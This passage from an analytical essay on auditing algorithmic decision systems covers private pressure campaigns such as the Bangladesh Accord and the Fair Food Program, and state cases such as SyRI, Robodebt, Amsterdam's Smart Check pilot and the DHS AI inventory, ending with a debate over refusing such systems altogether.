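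- Independent engineers inspected every factory that supplied a signatory and published the reports.
- Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs.
- If a factory refused to carry out repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
- Unions had half the votes on the governing committee and could take a brand to binding arbitration.
- Workers could complain confidentially and refuse unsafe work.

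By October 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. They recommended stopping production in 17 factories because the structures were so weak. By the end of the agreement's five-year term in 2018, factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards from the first inspections, though most had missed their deadlines. The Accord ended business with more than 100 factories that did not cooperate.

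Unions used the arbitration clause against two brands in 2016, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both cases ended in settlements. In one, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it towards repairs. Courts in well over 150 countries will enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, so the brands faced a credible threat of state enforcement even though no labour inspector supervised them.

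The Accord did not inspect boilers until after a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory it covered in July 2017. Bangladeshi courts could also obstruct its work. After a factory owner sued, a court order threatened to close its Dhaka office, and in 2020 a new body that includes the factory owners' associations took over its work there.

It is harder to tell how much the binding terms contributed. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies declined to sign and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no power to take members to arbitration. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The Alliance covered fewer factories, and both bodies measured their own progress, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But they make it hard to credit arbitration alone for the repairs. Both groups threatened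 to drop factories that refused repairs, and a factory that loses its main buyers may have to close.

Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports a randomised trial in 84 factories. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many existed only on paper. The Alliance, acting for private buyers, enforced the requirement in some randomly chosen factories before others. Compliance rose and some safety indicators improved modestly, mainly in factories with better managers.

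In a broader study, Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared Bangladeshi garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. This estimate reflects everything that changed after the disaster, including a higher minimum wage, so it does not isolate the Accord's effect.

### Tomatoes and the Fair Food Program

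Florida's tomato pickers used buyers in a similar way. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, began a boycott of Taco Bell in 2001. Four years later Taco Bell's parent company agreed to pay an extra cent per pound of tomatoes, which would go to the pickers. The growers' trade association at first threatened to fine members $100,000 if they took part. It dropped its opposition in 2010, and the Fair Food Program soon covered about 90% of Florida's tomato industry.

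Buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart sign binding contracts with the workers' coalition. They pay the premium and promise not to buy from growers the program has suspended. Auditors interview at least half of the workers on a typical farm, and workers can phone in complaints at any hour. Workers also teach one another their rights during paid hours. A grower that tolerates forced labour or sexual assault risks losing many of its largest customers at once, and growers probably fear that more than the penalties most labour inspectors can impose.

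Most figures on the program come from the council that monitors it, and no randomised study has tested its effects. Its design is still more convincing than an ordinary social audit's, because people who suffer a violation can report it at any hour and the buyer has already agreed to act. Wendy's has refused for years to join, which shows that a buyer that can withstand a boycott can stay out of the program.

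The law also helped the coalition. Federal prosecutors had brought several forced-labour cases against Florida farm bosses, which made the industry's denials hard to believe. American labour law generally stops unions from putting pressure on a company by targeting its customers, but it excludes farmworkers from both its protections and this ban. The coalition could therefore picket restaurants over the conduct of tomato growers. A union of warehouse workers would have had much less freedom to use the same tactic.

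### The case for voluntary audits

Supporters of voluntary audits can argue that they bring change faster than legislation. Brands signed the Accord within weeks of a disaster, and the companies audited in Gender Shades released new software within months. Legislation can take years, as it has with Colorado's AI law. A contract can also set a more exact test than most legislatures would write, and the parties can change it the following year.

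Companies can also require audits of suppliers outside their regulators' jurisdiction. A Swedish clothing chain could make inspection of a factory in Dhaka a condition of its orders, though no European regulator could have inspected the factory itself. Similarly, a large employer could require a software firm on the other side of the world, which New York City cannot regulate, to pass the same test for every country in which the employer hires.

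Demand from buyers could make a legal duty unnecessary. Suppose four vendors have tools with impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will assume that each has the average, 0.80, so the two vendors above the average gain by publishing audits. Buyers then expect a vendor that has not published to have a ratio of about 0.70, so the vendor at 0.75 publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the last vendor has the lowest ratio. Economists call this process unravelling. It breaks down if audits are expensive, if buyers do not care about the ratio, or if a vendor could have an innocent reason for not publishing, all of which are common with hiring tools.

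Insurers may care more about audits than buyers do. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings they had insured. An insurer that covers employers against discrimination claims could likewise ask for an audit. If a tool carries a 4% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim, the insurer expects to pay $20,000 a year. If an audit and repair reduce the chance to 1%, it expects to pay $5,000 and can offer most of the $15,000 difference as a discount. The discount might persuade employers who would ignore a campaigner. But employers face such claims only because discrimination law exists, so the federal retreat on disparate impact also weakens insurers' interest in audits.

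Payment-card companies already impose a private audit requirement on software. A shop that accepts cards must meet their data-security standard under its contract with a bank, and the largest shops need a yearly assessment. A shop that fails can face fines or lose the ability to take cards. The scheme works across borders and mostly without statutes. But as is usual with certificates, passing does not guarantee security. The retailer Target was certified in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing data on about 40 million cards. Card companies and banks persist with the scheme because fraud costs them money, whereas no equally powerful company loses money when a hiring tool rejects the wrong people.

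### Conditions for private pressure

The cases suggest five conditions that make private pressure more likely to work. These conditions come from a few campaigns, most chosen because they are well known, so they are an untested guide.

| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can withdraw business worth more than the repair | Clothing brands and tomato buyers | A hiring vendor whose customers like its tool |
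| The repair does not threaten the company's main source of profit | Face classifiers that needed retraining | Uber, which would pay for higher wages on every trip |
| Affected people can recognise a failure and report it safely | Pickers with a complaints line | Workers at Rana Plaza, who saw the cracks |
| Someone repeats the test after the promise | The East Manhattan restaurants | Most one-off academic audits |
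| Backing out is costly | Accord brands, which had signed for five years | Companies with a voluntary code |

A campaign can make up for one missing condition if another is strong enough. Repairs to Bangladeshi factories were expensive, for example, but losing every major buyer would have cost the owners more.

### From factories to scoring software

Decision-support software is in some ways easier to inspect than clothing factories. The Accord had to cover more than 1,600 buildings, whereas a few large vendors supply hiring software to thousands of employers. Universities, hospitals and large companies could sign an agreement to buy only from vendors that accept an assigned auditor and correct the problems the auditor finds. Civil-rights groups and unions could also sign, with the power to take a member to arbitration.

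The main difficulty with such an agreement is that an employer both buys the tool and makes the hiring decisions, so an honest audit may expose its own conduct and add to its legal risk. A clothing brand, by contrast, could blame the factory owner and demand repairs. An employer may also be satisfied with a tool that saves recruiters' time, even if it wrongly rejects some good applicants. A campaign would have to make joining more attractive than staying out, and no hiring tool has caused a disaster as visible as Rana Plaza.

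The people affected are also hard to organise. Rejected job applicants rarely meet, unlike tomato pickers, who travel to the fields together, or Uber drivers, who meet at airports and in online groups. Applicants often do not know that software scored them, and have usually moved on by the time anyone could contact them. Current employees are in a better position because a union can bargain over software that schedules shifts or ranks staff for promotion, and its members will notice if management breaks the agreement. Welfare claimants and borrowers fall in between, since they deal with the same office or lender for months or years and advice centres often know many of them.

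Applicants in Europe could pool the records that privacy law lets them request, as the Uber drivers did. An employer's reply might reveal an applicant's score and the data behind it. But an applicant's file may hold only one score and one rejection, while each driver's file contained years of trips and payments, so a few hundred files were enough to show how pay had changed. To compare selection rates, the auditor would also need files from the people the employer hired, who have little reason to complain and a new job to protect.

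## When the state itself runs the audited system

When a welfare office, police force, immigration agency or child-protection service uses a decision-support system, the state also employs the people who would enforce an audit. Private pressure is weaker too, because a claimant cannot take her claim to a rival welfare office the way a clothing brand can drop a factory. Even fines are much less effective, because they mostly move money from one public account to another.

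The state is not a single organisation, however, and some of its parts can restrain others.

### Self-checks and separate checks

An agency checks itself when its own staff decide whether a tool needs testing, run the tests and judge the results. Canada's directive works largely this way, because departments rate their own systems. One part of the state checks another when a court, an audit office, a legislature or a data protection authority examines the tool without needing the agency's permission.

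State agencies can easily skip their own internal checks. The Dutch tax administration had an internal privacy supervisor when it created a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. But *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a summary from the EU's board of data protection regulators (EDPB), reports that the administration did not involve the supervisor early on. The list had no statutory basis, and many entries were wrong.

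The separate bodies have different powers. A court can strike a system down, but only after somebody sues. A data protection authority can open its own investigation and impose a fine. An audit office can usually demand documents but only recommend changes. A legislature can repeal a law or bring down a government if a majority wants to. All of them depend on evidence that the agency holds.

### SyRI and its secret risk model

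A 2014 Dutch law let public bodies combine their records in a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes and property. The risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more for less common ones. If a person's total passed a cut-off, analysts checked for false alarms and could then issue a "risk report". The ministry could keep the report for two years without telling the person.

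Campaign groups and two writers sued in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The government refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, which an auditor would need, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid those signs. The judges did not see the model either, and wrote in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that they could not assess the government's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree.

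The court ruled the legislation unlawful because this secrecy meant nobody could verify that the risk of bias was under control, so the intrusion into people's private lives was unjustified. It accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling aim, and it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The applicants suing Workday have a harder task because they have to prove a disparity.

The judges also criticised the checks inside the government. Each participating body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed a project as a whole before it began. A steering group gave non-binding advice, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate belonged to this group, analysed the data for projects and could also take part in them.

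According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, several municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and the government did not appeal. The judges said that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves, so the ruling was narrower than Privacy First's claim that the court told the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents call "Super SyRI".

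### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration also used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare-benefit claims. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The algorithm only selected families, and much of the damage came from what officials did next. They often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error, so a family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid a €300 contribution might owe the full €10,000. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this practice. The country's highest administrative court, though separate from the tax administration, upheld it for years, until October 2019.

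Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists exposed the scandal, and the data protection authority then investigated. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax office should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018. The data protection authority called the use of these records discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

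The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, in December 2021, setting aside a policy that normally limited fines to €1 million per breach (Pinsent Masons, *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*). In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for the blacklist, which included 270,000 people (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Taxpayers paid that fine, which came to about €14 per person on the list. The authority's investigation was probably more useful than its fines, because it gave parents and politicians an official finding that the tax administration had broken the law.

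### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 the Australian government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. The software would average the annual total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. The student would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and would have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

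People could see the flaw without a statistical audit. Recipients complained from late 2016, journalists reported their stories, and a campaign called #NotMyDebt collected hundreds more. Two official checks still failed to stop the scheme. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish such decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also reviewed the scheme that year and mainly recommended clearer communication. A Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

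A lawsuit ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee report, later called for the Royal Commission, which reported in 2023.

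### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have. Nurses had previously used their judgement, but now they entered answers to a questionnaire and the algorithm assigned the hours. It cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and its lawyers did much of what an auditor would do. They obtained the algorithm, worked through individual cases and questioned its designers under oath. They found that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced many people's hours. They also learned of an assessor who had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. These errors made the case persuasive, but the state judge who barred the algorithm in May 2018 did so because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.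 The state introduced a different assessment in 2019.

| System | Who exposed the harm or risk | What stopped it | Part played by official reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Campaign groups and a union | A court judgment in 2020 | No independent review of projects |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, lawyers, politicians and journalists | Political pressure from 2019 | The regulator confirmed discrimination in 2020 |
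| Robodebt | Recipients and journalists | A lawsuit in 2019 | The Ombudsman's 2017 review left it running |
| Arkansas home care | Recipients and legal-aid lawyers | A court order in 2018 | None before the lawsuit |

These cases may make official audits look weaker than they are. They became famous because earlier checks had failed, and few people hear about a tool that an auditor stops in time. Rotterdam's may be one such tool. The city scored welfare recipients for fraud risk between 2017 and 2021, according to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, and its municipal audit office warned of possible bias in 2021. The best-known journalism about the tool appeared in 2023, so that reporting cannot have ended the tool's use, although some accounts suggest it did.

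Auditors can also take up a case after journalists report it. UK officials wrongly suspended child benefit for more than 17,000 families after faulty travel records, including unused airline bookings, made it look as though they had emigrated. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that the National Audit Office opened an inquiry after press coverage.

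### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid another scandal by testing its tool, Smart Check, before relying on it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to score welfare applications and decide which ones investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher share of faulty applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous claims, but not their gender or nationality.

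The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables that the council had criticised, including age. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the council's role as crucial, although the city continued the project for 20 months after the council advised it to stop.

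The first model did badly in tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* breaks down the model's results by citizenship.

| First model | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
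| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model was harsher on Dutch citizens. The city could have chosen that measure and reported no bias against migrants, but it chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases where applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors and more weight to cases where they had not. This removed most of the gap by nationality but made the model more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly.

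In 2023 the city ran the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be than others. Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The training data were unusual because more than half of the past cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

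Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better at finding faulty applications. The city says the model seemed to outperform the old method and that the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists could not settle the disagreement independently, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

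Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. No court or regulator had ordered the city to stop, so an agency can sometimes audit itself honestly. This was easier in Amsterdam because the city had made fairness a condition of continuing, Groot Wassink had to answer to elected councillors, and people remembered the childcare scandal. He told the council that critics would have been right to object if he had defended a biased algorithm.

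Stopping the tool did not make the process fair. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had tested them too and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

### The US Department of Homeland Security's inventory

Many governments now publish inventories of the AI systems they use. Outsiders can learn from an inventory which systems exist, whereas job applicants in New York City usually cannot find out which tools employers use. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory grew from 67 uses of AI to 158, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*.

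The department also decides which of its systems need safeguards. Under an April 2025 White House memo, a system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, and offer appeals. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that DHS avoids these duties by pointing out that a human reviews the output. Employers can avoid New York City's hiring law in the same way.

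Immigration officers use Palantir's ELITE app to find addresses of people they may deport. DHS first presumed the app was high-impact, then decided it was not, because officers check the leads. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for the app.

Part of Froude's argument is too broad. Froude reasons that an output always influences what officials do next because they cannot forget it once they have seen it. But if any influence were enough to make a system high-impact, almost every database search would qualify. Froude's example of surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The towers' software identifies moving objects that are probably people and alerts armed agents. The agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where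 they go.

DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline to have safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the border agency had downgraded a travellers' identity app without explanation and deleted the app's risk-management entries. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which exempts it from most of the rules, and deleted its safeguard entries. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding on a scale of one to five since 2019. ICE gave no reason, so the public cannot tell whether the score had failed a test.

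Some entries in the DHS AI inventory are complete but reveal little. Asked whether it monitors a face-recognition app for harm to civil rights, ICE answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gave no results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the inventory contained the required information, but this does not show that any of the systems work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS has not met even the current administration's minimal standards.

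The separate checks found problems that DHS had not reported. In 2024 the GAO looked at two cybersecurity entries in the public inventory and found that one was not AI. DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of the inventory without a formal justification. But neither body can order DHS to stop using a system. In October 2026 DHS adopted a policy that lets its own chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses (Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

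### New York City's own tools

New York City requires private employers to hire an independent auditor every year but is much less demanding of its own agencies. The State Comptroller examined the city's oversight of AI in agencies including the police and child services, and made three recommendations in 2023. A follow-up published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly implemented each of them. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had still not created procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

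City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that agencies tell the city which tools they use and that risk assessments are voluntary. The Comptroller found that the city had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. Without an independent check, nobody can tell whether the higher count reflects better reporting or more tools.

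City law also required an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints. In the summer the city said it had budgeted for six staff, but it had not announced any work by the office. As an outside auditor, the Comptroller could compare the city's promises with its records three years later, but could not make the city keep those promises.

### The case for refusing some systems

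Abolitionists, who want to shrink or end institutions such as prisons and immigration detention, doubt that better enforcement would solve the problem, because they think the police, immigration agencies and child-protection services harm poor and minority communities even when they follow their own rules. In *Torn Apart* (2022), the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts argues that the child-protection system punishes Black families for being poor.

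Abolitionists argue that audits hold these institutions to the wrong standard. A more accurate deportation tool helps officers deport more people, and an agency that fails an audit may respond by asking for a larger budget and better data. Audits can also require more surveillance, because testing for racial bias usually means recording people's race or nationality, and Dutch parents had good reason to fear such records. Abolitionists conclude that communities should refuse some systems altogether.

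Others reach a similar conclusion about particular uses without wanting to abolish the institution. Amnesty International opposes using AI in decisions about welfare benefits. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised Amsterdam, thought the city had followed every recommendation for responsible AI and was still doing something "fundamentally a bad idea". In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent algorithmic discrimination completely, partly because people can only establish it after it has happened, but finds it difficult to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

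Refusal and auditing sometimes support each other. In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned to end the police department's data-driven programmes, rather than improve them through an audit. Under this pressure, the police commission's inspector general reviewed one of them, LASER, which listed people whom the police considered likely offenders. The review found inconsistent criteria and poor records, which helped lead the department to end the programme in April 2019. A year later, the department dropped PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would occur, citing its budget.

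### Replies to the abolitionists

Enforcement can restrain a harmful institution without enlarging it. The judges in the SyRI case took a power away from a ministry, and nobody had to hire more investigators. The Arkansas order had the same effect. Abolitionists can answer that both rulings were decided on transparency or procedural grounds, and that both governments later replaced the systems. This is a fair criticism of what courts can achieve, but the people those systems scored were still better off without them.

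Private actors can coerce people too. If governments stopped enforcing rules on scoring software, landlords and employers could use it with less restraint, and applicants would lose the kind of discrimination claims that led to changes in SafeRent's scores. The abolitionist argument is therefore much stronger against giving resources to the police than against funding a labour inspectorate or a data protection authority, which do not usually jail or deport people.

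Private companies also supply the state's tools. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee after commercial face-recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent five months in jail. Vagle (2026) reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that the software's maker said police must corroborate its matches independently, and that the police have since changed their AI policy. A ban on police use would have protected Lipps more reliably than an accuracy test, since even very accurate software produces some false matches when it searches billions of photographs.

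Such a ban usually needs a law to last. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022. In 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, despite the remaining restrictions. Amsterdam's decision is even easier to reverse, because no law prevents a later administration from trying again. The EU's AI Act offers firmer protection against one kind of system. Since February 2025 it has prohibited tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person, and national authorities can enforce the prohibition.

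Abolitionists need not oppose laws of this kind. Many judge a reform by whether it gives an institution more money, data or authority. An order to stop using a system or delete a database gives the institution none of these, but a duty to test for bias may give it new data about the people it investigates. An independent body could hold those data instead and delete them after the test.

Refusing a tool can also leave an unfair practice in place, as it did in Amsterdam. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address its distrust of claimants and benefits that lagged behind living costs. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.
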